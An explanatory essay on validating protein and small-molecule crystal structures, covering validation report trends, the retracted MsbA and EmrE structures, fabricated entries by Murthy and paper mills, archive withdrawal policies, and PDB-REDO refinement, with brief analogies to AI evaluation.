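Shao, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Multivariate Analyses of Quality Metrics for Crystal Structures in the PDB Archive*, compared crystal structures deposited in 2012–13, before the new reports were introduced, with those deposited in 2014–15, afterward. The later structures had fewer clashes, better side chains and a better local fit to the density. Shao and colleagues credited the reports for these gains, which were similar across resolutions and molecule sizes.

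Smart and colleagues were less sure, because they looked at a much longer period and found that the geometry of protein structures had been improving for years. The gains between 2012 and 2015 looked like a continuation of that trend. They thought the reports had probably helped, along with better software and growing awareness of validation, but they could not separate these causes.

Other evidence suggests the improvement began earlier. Gore and colleagues found that the spread of Ramachandran outliers changed little until about 2005 and then began to narrow. In 2016, only 25 new crystal structures, or 0.2 per cent of the year's total, had more than 5 per cent outliers.

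Brzezinski and colleagues ranked all 141,154 X-ray structures in the archive in December 2019, the oldest from 1972. They gave each one an overall score by averaging its percentiles for R-free, RSRZ and geometry. About one entry in eight lacked at least one of the measures, so they estimated the missing values statistically. Quality had risen substantially over the previous ten years, after several years of stagnation. They found almost the same trend when they scored each structure by its worst percentile instead of its average, and when they left out the estimated values.

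On this evidence, the recovery started around 2010, a few years before the reports were introduced. The wwPDB had made depositing structure factors compulsory in 2008, which Gore and colleagues consider another likely cause. They cite an older finding that crystallographers with a poor R-free were much less likely to deposit their data when doing so was optional.

Comparing journals does not clearly show whether requiring validation reports improves structures either. Brzezinski and colleagues found that more highly cited journals had tended to publish worse structures twenty years earlier, but that this was no longer true. Among the 25 journals with the most structures, *Nature* and *Science* improved most over the last decade of the study. *Nature* requires validation reports, but *Science* is not on the wwPDB's list of journals that do, so a formal requirement cannot easily explain both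 improvements.

The modelling of ligands, the small molecules such as drugs that bind to a protein, did not improve. Shao and colleagues found no significant change in its quality, and Gore and colleagues found that ligand bond lengths and angles had been no better or worse for a decade. This may be because the reports, which cover ligands too, gave crystallographers poor guidance on them. The software flagged 34 per cent of the ligands whose fit to the density it could score. *Validation of ligands in macromolecular structures determined by X-ray crystallography* (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018) found that the score produced many false alarms and missed many real problems.

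The fit of the protein itself to the density also improved much less than its geometry. In structures from before 1997, the median share of RSRZ outliers was below 2 per cent. It rose to about 4 per cent in 2007 and has since fallen only to about 3 per cent. Smart and colleagues suggest that the share may have risen because crystallographers were attempting larger and more difficult structures. They do not expect it to approach zero, because most maps have some regions that are hard to interpret. In *ValTrendsDB*, Horský, Bendová and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 1,700 pairs of properties and likewise found that geometry was improving steadily, while only some measures of fit to the density were improving.

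The reports may well have helped sustain the improvement, but it began before them. The wwPDB introduced them for all new crystal structures, so there is no comparison group of similar depositors without them.

### Clean reports as a goal

Smart and colleagues warn that authors may start to treat a clean report as a goal in itself. A crystallographer can move a flagged amino acid just far enough to bring it within the accepted limits, which is unlikely to bring it closer to its true position. If many authors did this, they would be optimising the headline measures directly, and the measures would lose the property for which the wwPDB chose them.

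Deleting the flagged parts is even easier. Suppose a structure model has 200 amino acids and four are Ramachandran outliers, so the summary gives 2 per cent. Deleting those four would reduce the figure to zero and remove any clashes involving them. Some of the measured density would then have no atoms in it, but in 2018 the report did not check for this. R-free would rise, though Smart and colleagues expect only a small increase.

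A careful reader could still notice the gap, because the report's diagram of each protein chain shows in grey any amino acids that were in the sample but are missing from the structure model. Crystallographers often have a good reason to leave amino acids out, since they normally do not model regions where the density is unclear. The reader would therefore have to check the density map to find out whether the authors could not see the missing part or removed it to improve their percentiles.

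Even without gaming, good percentiles are only indirect evidence of accuracy. Terwilliger and Bricogne point out that a structure with an unlikely Ramachandran plot is probably inaccurate, but the plot does not measure how far the atoms are from their true positions. A good plot may also depend little on the experimental data. Read and colleagues note that crystallographers can get excellent Ramachandran results from data with a resolution worse than 4 Å if they start from accurate structures of the protein's separate parts.

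## The MsbA structures and an error the statistics missed

In December 2006, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute retracted three papers from *Science* on the structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE. It retracted two more papers, in other journals, in 2007. All five contained the same accidental error, which came from a few lines of the group's own software.

Both proteins sit in the cell membrane and carry substances across it. MsbA is one of the ABC transporters, a large family including pumps that help bacteria and tumours resist drugs. EmrE belongs to an unrelated family and removes a range of toxic compounds from the bacterium *E. coli*. Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* reports that the five papers had 729 citations by the end of 2006.

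| Published | Journal | Structure | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Science* | MsbA from *E. coli* | 4.5 Å |
| 2003 | *Journal of Molecular Biology* | MsbA from *Vibrio cholerae* | 3.8 Å |
| 2004 | *PNAS* | EmrE alone | 3.8 Å |
| 2005 | *Science* | MsbA from *Salmonella typhimurium* | 4.2 Å |
| 2005 | *Science* | EmrE with a bound compound | 3.7 Å |

### How the map became a mirror image

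Chang's group used heavy atoms to estimate the phases, soaking compounds of osmium, mercury or arsenic into the crystals. Most reflections come in pairs that would be equally bright if all atoms scattered X-rays in the ordinary way. Heavy atoms make one member of each pair slightly brighter than the other. Crystallographers call this difference in brightness the anomalous difference and can work out phases from it.

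The group converted the measured brightnesses into amplitudes with an in-house program, whose source code was unavailable. The program swapped the labels of the two amplitudes in each pair. If a pair should have been 105 and 95, a difference of +10, it became 95 and 105, a difference of −10. The average of each pair and the size of the difference were still correct, but the sign of the difference was wrong for every pair.

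Phasing software first uses the sizes of the differences to locate the heavy atoms. The sizes fit the true arrangement and its mirror image equally well, so crystallographers normally calculate a density map from each and keep the one that looks like a protein. When the signs of the differences are correct, that map comes from the true arrangement. With the signs reversed, the readable map came from the mirror image and showed a mirror-image protein, so Chang's group chose the wrong map by following the usual procedure.

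Proteins differ from their mirror images because cells build them from left-handed amino acids, and their helices almost always wind to the right. At high resolution, a crystallographer would soon find that only right-handed amino acids fitted a mirror-image map. But at 4.5 Å, it is very hard to see which way a helix winds. The group's first paper described its maps as excellent for tracing the protein chain.

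The group then built a normal protein into the mirror-image map. Many helices were in the right places apart from the reflection, but the path of the chain was wrong. The density was also broken in the loops between the helices, and the group connected some helices incorrectly. Crystallographers can guard against this by growing the protein with selenium in one kind of amino acid, which marks known points along the chain, but the group had no such data.

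Chang told Gawrylewski that about ten lines of the program caused the error. He had trusted its output as much as he would a social security number and "didn't question it then."

### Repeating the mistake on purpose

In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Philip Jeffrey of Princeton University tested whether standard software would reveal a reversal like this. He used data from part of the viral protein MC159, at a resolution of 1.8 Å, and from S2P, an enzyme that cuts proteins inside the membrane, at 3.8 Å. Both structures were already known. He wrote a simple program to reverse the sign of every anomalous difference, and ran the original and reversed data through the same phasing software.

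The table gives a statistic that crystallographers use to judge phases, a correlation based on reflections that the software temporarily leaves out. Higher values are better. The last two columns cover the two possible arrangements of the heavy atoms.

| Protein | Data | Arrangement with a readable map | Other arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC159 | original | 73.5% | 53.0% |
| MC159 | reversed | 73.6% | 57.8% |
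| S2P | original | 64.8% | 60.4% |
| S2P | reversed | 64.3% | 59.0% |

The correlation helps a crystallographer choose between the two arrangements, but it is almost the same for correct and reversed data. The other statistics Jeffrey examined were no more useful. The MC159 maps were equally clear mirror images of each other. A second phasing package gave him the same results.

The statistics looked normal because the program had swapped every pair. Reversing all the signs gives the data that a mirror-image crystal would have produced, and those data are internally consistent. When Jeffrey used the reversed data to map the heavy atoms, they appeared exactly where they would be in the mirror-image arrangement. He also solved a structure by starting from a mirror-image model of S2P, with essentially the same scores as usual. If the program had swapped only some of the pairs, the differences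 would have been inconsistent with one another and the statistics would probably have been worse.

*Structures of ABC transporters*, a 2020 review, treats the retractions as a warning about low-quality density data. Poor resolution made the reflection hard to see in the MsbA maps, but Jeffrey's results for MC159 show that the phasing statistics would have looked normal even with excellent data.

To find an error like this, someone has to compare the result with information that did not pass through the faulty program, such as the known handedness of amino acids. The same applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a harness cuts off the last line of every answer before saving and grading it. An outsider who regraded the saved transcripts would get the same wrong scores.

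### Lowering R-free

R-free was high enough to be some warning, because the structure models had errors besides their wrong handedness. When Chang's group refined a single structure model of *E. coli* MsbA, R was 0.38 and R-free was 0.45. In December 2007, crystal structures in the archive at 4.0 to 4.5 Å had an average R-free of 0.33, and the highest was 0.45.

The group blamed disorder in the crystal, meaning that the protein molecules differed slightly in shape or position. To represent these differences, it refined 16 overlapping copies of the structure model at once. R fell to 0.27 and R-free to 0.38. The group also used multiple copies for *V. cholerae* MsbA, where R fell from 0.38 to 0.24 and R-free from 0.41 to 0.33.

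A model with 16 copies needs 16 times as many parameters as a model with one. By Merritt's rule, a typical crystal at 4.5 Å supplies only about 0.7 measurements per atom, or about one measurement for every 23 atoms with 16 copies. The gap between R and R-free widened from 0.07 to 0.11, a sign of overfitting. R-free still improved because atoms in the different copies could spread out and cover density that a single wrong chain had missed. The group took the improvement as evidence of disorder, but the structure was wrong.

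Choosing the held-out reflections at random also made R-free look better. The repeating unit of each crystal contained several copies of the protein, eight for *E. coli* MsbA. When those copies are alike, some reflections carry much the same information as others, so fitting the rest partly fitted the held-out ones too. Crystallographers can reduce this leak by holding out whole bands of reflections at similar resolution. Jeffrey could not easily measure how much the leak had affected R-free. An AI evaluator would have a similar problem if the final test questions were reworded versions of the ones used for tuning.

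For at least three of the five structures, the group also discarded reflections whose amplitude was less than twice the estimated error. Weak reflections are hard to fit, so leaving them out improves the statistics. Chang's group later published a corrected structure of *E. coli* MsbA and reported the figures with and without this cutoff. The cutoff lowered R from 0.28 to 0.24 and R-free from 0.31 to 0.28, but reduced the share of possible reflections used from 97 to 65 per cent.

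The corrected structures also show that R-free was a poor guide to which structures were wrong. In the table below, the retracted structures are modeled as multiple copies and the corrected ones as a single model.

| Structure | Retracted: R | Retracted: R-free | Corrected: R | Corrected: R-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| MsbA, *S. typhimurium* | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
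| EmrE with bound compound | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| EmrE alone | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

In three of the four cases, the wrong structure had the lower R-free. The comparison is rough, because three of the corrected structures were solved at lower resolution than the ones they replaced. The gap between R and R-free was wider in all four retracted structures, but for EmrE it was 0.03, compared with 0.02 in the corrected structure, and was unlikely to alarm a referee.

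Jeffrey also checked plausibility by counting how many amino acids in each MsbA structure lined up with HisP, a bacterial protein whose structure was published in 1998. Part of HisP closely resembles part of MsbA. For *E. coli* MsbA, 90 amino acids lined up in the correct structure and only 44 in the wrong one. For the *S. typhimurium* protein, more lined up in the wrong structure (195) than in the correct one (176). Chang's group knew of the resemblance when it built its models, which may have biased the result. In Kleywegt's terms, this would make the comparison a weak test.

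Jeffrey calls the original swap a simple mistake. He is more critical of what followed, and concludes that getting R-free into the "publishable range" seems to have mattered more than checking how well the structure models fitted the density.

### How other researchers exposed it

Some scientists had doubted the first MsbA structure from the start. Biochemical experiments on related transporters suggested a different arrangement, but nobody had another complete structure to compare it with. Christopher Higgins, who studied ABC transporters at Imperial College London, told Gawrylewski, "We looked at [the structure] and knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why." In 2003 Kaspar Locher, a crystallographer in Zurich, said in The Scientist's *A tale of two transporters* that the structure "came as a surprise".

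In September 2006 Locher and Roger Dawson published the structure of Sav1866, a related transporter from *Staphylococcus aureus*. The structure had a resolution of 3.0 Å and an R-free of 0.272, according to RCSB PDB's *Multidrug ABC transporter SAV1866*. Its helix arrangement agreed with the biochemical evidence and with electron microscope images of a human transporter, but differed fundamentally from that in the MsbA structures. Chang's group then traced the discrepancy to its conversion program.

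The evidence against the X-ray structures of EmrE was older. Electron microscopists had published a structure in 2003, and the two X-ray structures that followed were completely different from it. Christopher Tate drew attention to the conflict in 2006, as Korkhov and Tate recount in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (2009). Chang's group later removed the error and reanalysed its original X-ray data, which were still usable. The abstract in the RCSB PDB entry describes the corrected structures as "highly similar" to the one from electron microscopy.

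All five of Chang's papers, which had seemed to support one another, depended on the same program. Jeffrey adds that the group's earlier structures clearly influenced how it interpreted later maps, although the group measured new phases each time.

Other laboratories had spent five years interpreting their experiments using the wrong structures. Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, reports that several scientists could not publish results that seemed to contradict those structures. He knew of at least one who had a grant application rejected for the same reason. He blames journals for valuing the first report of a structure over the second, and praises Locher for carrying on after another group had apparently beaten him by five years.

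Petsko argues that the only reliable test of a structure is whether it makes sense given what scientists already know about the molecule. That test would have caught the error in the MsbA structure, but it can also make correct findings look wrong. Both the retracted and the corrected EmrE structures have two molecules paired in opposite directions across the membrane. *Structure and dynamics of the drug-bound bacterial transporter EmrE in lipid bilayers*, from 2021, explains that this arrangement was controversial because nobody had found a membrane protein like it. Several other methods have since supported the arrangement.

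### What fuller deposition could have shown

After the retractions, Tom Terwilliger of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote to a crystallographers' mailing list that authors should have to deposit everything needed to repeat their analysis, including the anomalous data. He argued that if Chang's group had done so, others could have discovered the problem and perhaps corrected it.

Whether anyone else could have found the error would have depended largely on which version of the data the group deposited. If it had deposited only the converted amplitudes, anyone who repeated the phasing would have got normal statistics and a mirror-image map. They might have noticed the reversed helices in the structures at 3.7 or 3.8 Å, since Jeffrey could see which way the helices wound in his S2P map at 3.8 Å, but they would probably have missed them at 4.5 Å. With the original brightness measurements or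 the diffraction images, they could have done the conversion with other software and found that the signs disagreed. The archive's 2008 rule would not have guaranteed access to either, because it covers processed data and the swap happened during processing.

Structure factors would still have helped others judge the fit by letting them refine a single structure model against all the measurements, including the weak ones, and see how high R-free really was. Terwilliger also wanted journals to require omit maps. An omit map avoids model bias because the crystallographer leaves part of the structure model out of the whole calculation and checks whether density for it still appears.

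With the source code, outsiders might have found the swap directly. Jeffrey recommends using widely distributed, well-tested programs instead of in-house ones. Such programs can contain errors too, but many laboratories run them on many different proteins, so somebody is more likely to notice.

Some of the MsbA and EmrE entries had only one atom for each amino acid, the central carbon of its backbone. Those atoms alone are not enough to calculate the backbone twists, check the side chains or look for most clashes, so three of the five headline measures in today's validation report would be of no use. Chang's group deposited its corrected structures in the same form. wwPDB's *X-ray Structure Validation Summary Report 3B5W*, which covers the corrected *E. coli* MsbA, lists 4,576 atoms, or 572 for each of the eight copies of the protein.

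## Fabricated crystal structures and the slow correction of the record

Chang's group retracted its *Science* papers about three months after another laboratory's structure contradicted them. Correction took much longer in the case of H. M. Krishna Murthy, a crystallographer at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, who denied wrongdoing. Other crystallographers questioned one of his structures in 2006, but the Protein Data Bank did not withdraw the last of his 12 fabricated entries until 2018.

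### Data that fitted too well

In 2006, a single issue of *Nature* included three structures of C3b, an immune system protein, from Murthy's group, the company Genentech and Piet Gros's laboratory at Utrecht University. According to Grant, in *Crystallographer faked data*, Gros learned from one of his students that Murthy's structure, entry 2HR0, had problems. There were huge gaps between its layers of molecules. A crystal holds together because neighbouring molecules touch, so nothing was supporting these layers. Gros asked Murthy about the gaps and was not satisfied with the answers, so he consulted independent crystallographers, including Axel Brünger, the inventor of R-free. They agreed that the structure seemed to be fake.

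Gaps alone might have come from a careless mistake, but the university's investigators found stronger evidence by comparing the structure model with its data. CMBI, a bioinformatics centre in Nijmegen, has published their findings on each entry with its own comments. In 2HR0, 30 pairs of atoms were less than 2.2 Å apart, which was chemically impossible. When a crystallographer misplaces an atom, the density map usually shows a problem, because the measurements came from a crystal in which the atom was somewhere else. But the map for 2HR0 had clear density at every impossible contact. This strongly suggested that the structure factors had been calculated from the structure model rather than measured from a crystal.

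R-free gives no protection against this kind of fraud. If a fabricator computes all the measurements from the structure model, the held-out ones will fit as well as the rest. In 2HR0 the gap between R and R-free was unusually small, so the entry would have looked excellent on a data check alone. The investigators also needed a plausibility check, which showed that a real crystal could not have produced the features that the data fitted so well.

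Real protein crystals hold a good deal of liquid, which affects the diffraction even though its molecules have no fixed positions. This effect was missing from the fabricated data for six of Murthy's entries, according to the US Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018), in which a judge upheld the federal case against him. The error estimates in 2HR0 were also far too large. They ran as high as 9,948, when the largest amplitude was 14,215. In a real experiment, the errors cover only a small fraction of the range of the amplitudes.

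Entry 1CMW, a structure of the DNA-copying enzyme Taq polymerase, failed a check against 1TAQ, the existing structure of the enzyme that Murthy had started from. His paper described refining the temperature factors, which describe how smeared out each atom is. But his values were exactly 16.00 lower than those in 1TAQ. Refinement would have changed each atom's value by a different amount, so he must have copied the old values and subtracted 16.

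Another comparison involved two versions of the same structure, a dengue virus enzyme bound to an inhibitor. After Gros and his colleagues pointed out bad contacts in 1DF9, Murthy replaced it with 2QID, which he called a corrected file.

| | 1DF9 | 2QID |
|---|---|---|
| Water molecules | 331 | 176 |
| Contacts under 2.0 Å between water and protein | 188 | 0 |
| Reflections | 41,212 | 41,212 |
| R | 0.199 | 0.199 |
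| R-free | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The two files were otherwise identical, so Murthy had apparently just deleted 155 water molecules. Every atom in a structure model contributes to the calculated amplitudes, so removing that many should have changed R and R-free, but both stayed the same to three decimal places.

He also altered entry 1G40, the structure of a protein that the vaccinia virus uses against the immune system. In February 2007 he changed two dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit, from 115.4 and 121.9 Å to 104.4 and 141.9 Å, and blamed a typing error. The new dimensions closed an impossible gap in the crystal but made some molecules collide. They also implied a different diffraction pattern, with more reflections than he had reported.

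### Warnings without consequences

To find out whether referees could have caught Murthy at the time, CMBI reinstalled the autumn 1999 version of WHAT_CHECK, a validation program, and ran it on his entries. In 1BEF, another dengue virus structure, the backbone twists were almost six standard deviations from normal, and the protein's surface looked like that of a membrane protein. The program listed hundreds of clashes in some other entries. CMBI concluded that referees with these reports would have had "a fair chance" of spotting the problems. Seven of the nine papers that federal investigators later judged fraudulent appeared after 1999.

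CMBI already knew the entries were suspect, which makes warnings easier to interpret. Bad geometry also does not distinguish fraud from incompetence. Two anonymous referees who examined 2HR0 early in the affair thought it premature to choose between the two. A fabricator can also pass some of these tests. The university considered the geometry of 1CMW "essentially normal", although CMBI called it awful. But a referee can reject a paper without proving fraud, and a report showing hundreds of clashes would have been reason enough to ask for an explanation.

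The Departmental Appeals Board found that archive staff had flagged clashes and other faults in Murthy's deposits more than once and invited him to correct them, but he went ahead without doing so. The judge described the archive as an "honor system", and depositors can still leave such faults uncorrected.

Murthy argued that he had made honest mistakes of a kind found in every structure. He put the average at 46 "physically impossible features" per entry and said investigators should have compared his work with the other 132,000 structures in the archive. The judge found no support for the figure. He decided the case without a hearing because he thought the undisputed facts allowed only one conclusion, that Murthy had either invented the structures or not cared whether they were true. He relied heavily on the repetition of the same impossible errors over almost a decade. Murthy could have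 given sworn testimony but did not.

The university's investigators never saw any raw data that supported the structures. The archive did not require diffraction images, so Murthy could deposit computed amplitudes without also faking the images.

### Who could withdraw the entries

Gros and his colleagues sent their criticism to *Nature* in December 2006. Three years later the university announced its findings and asked for all 12 entries to be removed and ten papers to be retracted. The archive then withdrew the entries in four stages, which wwPDB listed in its 2018 statement on the case.

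| Date | Entries withdrawn | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2009 | 1BEF | retraction by the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* |
| 9 February 2010 | 1CMW, 1DF9, 2QID | retractions by two journals |
| 13 January 2016 | 2HR0 | retraction by *Nature* |
| 9 May 2018 | the other seven | request from a federal agency |

Authors can have their own entries withdrawn, usually to replace them with better structures. A journal can request a withdrawal when it retracts the paper. If it retracts the paper without requesting one, the archive contacts the people involved and decides whether the reasons for the retraction also undermine the structure. An employer or other third party can also request a withdrawal, but the archive will act only if the journal has retracted the main paper or a government or supranational agency has published a formal report. Each withdrawn entry must state the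 reason for its withdrawal.

The University of Alabama was a third party under these rules, so its conclusion that the structures were probably fabricated was not enough to remove them. The archive had to wait for journals to retract the papers. *Nature* took six years to do so, even though its news pages had described the fraud in 2009 as the largest ever in protein crystallography. Retraction Watch could not find out why. Three of the paper's six authors agreed with the retraction, Murthy and one other opposed it, and the sixth did not reply.

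Other journals did even less. In April 2018 the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) announced its finding of misconduct and barred Murthy from federal contracts and grants for ten years. Its notice covers nine papers, of which journals had retracted four and *PNAS* had attached an expression of concern to two more. The notice records no action on the other three, which were in *Cell* and *Biochemistry*. The archive withdrew the last seven entries, which came from the five unretracted papers, less than a month after ORI asked. By then, other researchers had cited Murthy's fraudulent papers at least 622 times.

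Weichenberger, Pozharski and Rupp (2017), in *Twilight reloaded*, argue that the archive's rules are too weak. They point to two entries, 3JTI and 2PQ2, whose models contain a short protein fragment that the data do not support. Both entries had been marked "to be published" for years, but no paper had appeared. They do not accuse anyone of inventing these structures. A journal cannot retract a paper that does not exist, and a government agency is unlikely to investigate a poor structure, so in practice only an entry's own authors could have it removed.

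### One data set, 18 structures

Fraud on a larger scale came to light in published structures of small molecules, such as metal complexes and organic compounds. *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, a journal of the International Union of Crystallography, published several thousand short reports of such structures a year. In 2010 it announced that at least 70 of the structures it had published were false.

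The journal had an automatic checker, checkCIF, which the union had begun developing in the 1990s to cope with the rising number of submissions. CIF is the standard file format for crystal structures. Anthony Spek, a crystallographer at Utrecht who wrote much of the software, gives its history in *On the SHELX, PLATON and IUCr/checkCIF crystal structure validation platform* (Spek, 2026). The first tests looked for missing information and values outside the normal range. Later tests, from Spek's program PLATON, recalculate results from the data, for example to find symmetry that the authors had missed.

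The program now runs 572 tests, according to *A survey of crystallographic quality metrics from CIFs*. It produces alerts at four levels. Level A indicates a potentially serious problem, B a less serious one and C a departure from typical values. Level G is mostly for information. Authors are generally expected to investigate A, B and C alerts and either correct or explain the problem.

Spek discovered the fraud by accident while testing new versions of the checks on the journal's back issues. Some structures had odd distances between a metal atom and its neighbours. Others failed the Hirshfeld test, which checks that two bonded atoms appear to vibrate by similar amounts along the bond between them. If a structure model contains the wrong element, the refinement software compensates mainly by increasing or decreasing that atom's apparent vibration, so it no longer matches its neighbour's.

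A wrong element can be an honest mistake. *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts* (Clegg, 2021) describes a "copper" atom that was almost certainly bromine, a case Clegg dealt with as an editor of the journal. In the cases that Spek found, however, several supposedly different compounds shared the same measurements. Spek's colleague at Utrecht, Toine Schreurs, had written a program to compare two files of structure factors, and it confirmed the copying in all the problem structures. The authors had taken data from a genuine structure, replaced one or more atoms and published the result as a new compound. In the worst case, 18 "structures" came from one data set.

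The trick worked because X-rays scatter from electrons, and the authors swapped atoms or groups for others with similar numbers of electrons. Copper has 29 electrons and zinc has 30. A CH₂ group, an NH group and an oxygen atom have eight each. A nitro group has 23, the same as a carboxylic acid group. The false structures fitted the data slightly worse than the real ones, but not by enough to make a referee suspicious. The authors also changed the dimensions of the repeating unit by up to 4 per cent and deleted some reflections, which made the copying harder to detect.

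The 70 papers came from two groups at Jinggangshan University in China, whose authors agreed to the retractions. Editors had rejected other suspicious submissions, but had reasonably taken each one for an isolated case of incompetence or error. They could recognise the pattern only by comparing entries. A repository of AI evaluation results could run a similar comparison to find identical saved answers submitted under two different model names.

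Another group examined whether a plausibility check could have exposed the false structures without any comparison. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations* describes a method that computes the forces between atoms and moves them to the positions of lowest energy. In organic structures from the retracted set, atoms moved by about 0.5 Å, which showed that the published versions were wrong. But the structures' authors could have replied that they had merely misplaced some hydrogen atoms, whereas identical data were much harder to explain away.

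The copying was visible because the journal had archived the structure factor files, which Spek calls "key" to the discovery. Helliwell and Massera (2022), in *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis*, likewise credit the requirement to supply data with exposing such frauds, even when the data were false. The union's journals and other major ones now make depositing structure factors compulsory.

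### The paper-mill entries

In April 2022 David Bimler, who investigates suspect papers under the pseudonym Smut Clyde, posted a preprint linking about 800 papers to one paper mill. Paper mills produce poor or invented papers and sell authorship of them. Bimler connected the papers by their recycled images, odd phrases and irrelevant references. He told Chemistry World that all the authors were doctors at Chinese hospitals, who needed international publications for promotion. In Beijing, for instance, a 2020 policy required doctors to have two first-author papers to become a deputy chief physician and three to become a chief physician.

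The Cambridge Structural Database, the main archive for small molecules, contained 992 of the crystal structures reported in the papers. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which runs the database, attached a public note to each one within weeks. It also removed them from the subsets it prepares for large-scale analysis, but it waited for journals to act before retracting any entries. The results come from the CCDC's running account, except for the number of unresolved entries, which is calculated here as the remainder.

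| Date | Retracted | Cleared | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 361 | 39 | 592 |
| December 2024 | 672 | 39 | 281 |
| December 2025 | 686 | 39 | 267 |

Only 14 more entries were retracted during 2025, so the centre decided to keep most of the 267 in the database without their three-dimensional coordinates. Users can still find them by name, formula or chemical diagram, but not by shape. For a small number whose data also raised concerns, the centre removed the diagram as well. It will retract an entry if the journal retracts the paper, and restore the entry in full if the journal closes its investigation without taking action.

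Removing the coordinates also keeps these structures out of Mogul, the centre's software that crystallographers use to check new structures against typical bond lengths and angles. A few hundred suspect entries can hardly affect the averages for common bonds in a database of 1,431,347 structures (CCDC, *CSD Entries*, 2026). They could affect the averages more for rare chemical groups, where the software has few examples.

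The centre has not shown that most of these structures were invented. By 2023 it had found 36 with almost the same reflection data as another entry that had a different chemical formula, the same pattern Spek had found in 2010. Where authors had not supplied reflection data, it had much less evidence. *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) quotes François-Xavier Coudert, a computational chemist in France, as saying that the centre had probably caught people who faked structures "but not very cleverly". He thought a careful, physically realistic fake would probably escape detection, although he doubted that thousands of them remained. Sylvain Bernès, a crystallographer in Mexico, warned that detecting a fake takes longer than making one.

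### Whether archives should wait for journals

The centre's main argument for waiting is that its database is a record of what scientists have published. It also had reason to be cautious about the evidence. CCDC's *November 2023 Update on Our Ongoing Investigations* (2023) points out that Bimler's preprint alleged that the papers were fabricated but did not claim that the crystal data were. Reviews by publishers and the centre later found no current concerns about 39 structures, which would have been lost if the centre had deleted all 992 in 2022. Gregory Ferrence, a chemist at Illinois State University, was at first bothered that the centre had only flagged the entries, but he came to see its job as archiving what journals had accepted, not reviewing the work again.

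Similarity between entries also needs careful interpretation. *Duplicate Dilemma*, by Johnson, Bruno and other staff of the centre, responds to an analysis that found 8,343 near-duplicates in the database. Many are probably repeat measurements of the same compound, which are a normal part of science. The researcher who did the analysis had earlier found five pairs in which different compounds had exactly the same coordinates. The centre and the journals investigated, and three structures were corrected or retracted. The others received a public remark about the finding.

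But some journals never act. Singh Chawla reports that many of the paper-mill entries came from predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee and often have no interest in retracting papers. An archive that waits for these journals to retract may wait indefinitely, while researchers who analyse thousands of entries at once use the suspect structures without reading the notes. Weichenberger and colleagues want the whole field to agree on policies for removing clearly misleading entries. Murthy's case supports their proposal, since seven of his entries remained for more than eight years even though a university had investigated with help from outside experts.

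Relying on journals can also remove good data. When a journal retracts a paper for any reason, the centre retracts the associated structures, even if nobody has found fault with them. It keeps the publication record but deletes the chemical diagram, the coordinates and most of the description, according to CCDC's *Retractions in the Cambridge Structural Database*. The database had 1,173 retracted structures in May 2025. Some of those from the paper mill may have been genuine, even though the papers describing them were worthless.

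There is therefore a strong case for waiting before making a finding of misconduct, which requires evidence from notebooks, co-authors and employers that an archive cannot demand. The case for delaying a warning is much weaker. The centre took only a few weeks to flag the paper-mill entries and exclude them from its prepared subsets, and it could reverse both steps when a structure was cleared. Withholding the coordinates is a stronger measure but also reversible.

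Archives can also help journals before publication. The Cambridge centre lets publishers see unreleased data and checkCIF reports and pass them to referees, whereas referees of protein structures have to ask the authors for the data. The Crystallography Open Database, a separate collection of about half a million structures, planned in 2023 to send suspicious submissions to volunteer crystallographers before accepting them. Ferrence thinks it unfair to expect referees to look for fraud, because that leaves them less time to judge the science. Referees also need data to check, but the union's chief executive, Alex Stanley, told Singh Chawla that some journals were still publishing structures without the structure factors.

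## Rechecking and repairing published structures

Structures with honest errors are often worth repairing, and any crystallographer can try if the authors deposited their measurements. But *PDB_REDO* (Joosten, Salzemann and colleagues, 2009) observes that crystallographers often seem to lose interest in a structure once they have deposited it. Even good structures go out of date as software improves. Robbie Joosten and his colleagues at CMBI, the Nijmegen centre that published the evidence on Murthy's entries, therefore wrote PDB-REDO, software that refits old structures automatically.

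### How PDB-REDO refits a structure

PDB-REDO starts from the structure model and structure factors in the archive. Joosten, Joosten and colleagues (2012) describe the full procedure in a second paper called *PDB_REDO*:

1. The software puts the measurements into a standard format and checks the held-out reflections. If R-free is lower than R, for example, the authors may have marked the wrong reflections, so the software does not use that R-free as its baseline.
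2. It recalculates R. If the result still differs from the authors' figure by more than 0.10 after several attempts to explain the gap, it abandons the entry.
3. It decides how detailed a description of atomic motion the data can support. With more than 18 reflections per atom it uses nine parameters for each atom, and with between 3 and 13.5 it uses four. Otherwise it tests two descriptions and compares them.
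4. It refines the structure model with up to seven different balances between the measurements and standard geometry, and picks the best result.
5. It deletes water molecules that have little density, turns round misoriented pieces of backbone, refits side chains and adds missing ones. Then it refines the model again.
6. It runs the validation program WHAT_CHECK and publishes the new version in a separate databank. The original stays in the Protein Data Bank.

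The fourth step automates a choice that takes a lot of work by hand. If the software gives too much weight to standard bond lengths and angles, it can hide real distortions in important places, such as the site where an enzyme works. If it gives them too little, the geometry becomes unrealistic. Joosten and colleagues could not predict the best balance from the resolution, so the software tries several. The 2009 version rejected any candidate whose bond angles were typically more than 3.0° from ideal, or whose R-free exceeded R by more than 0.05. It then chose the lowest R-free among the rest, as in this invented example:

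| Weight on the measurements | Deviation of bond angles | R | R-free | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.3° | 0.175 | 0.223 | rejected for its angles |
| 0.50 | 2.6° | 0.178 | 0.230 | rejected for overfitting |
| 0.10 | 1.8° | 0.190 | 0.232 | chosen |
| 0.01 | 1.0° | 0.212 | 0.245 | acceptable, but R-free is higher |

If no candidate had a lower R-free than the starting model, the software kept the starting model.

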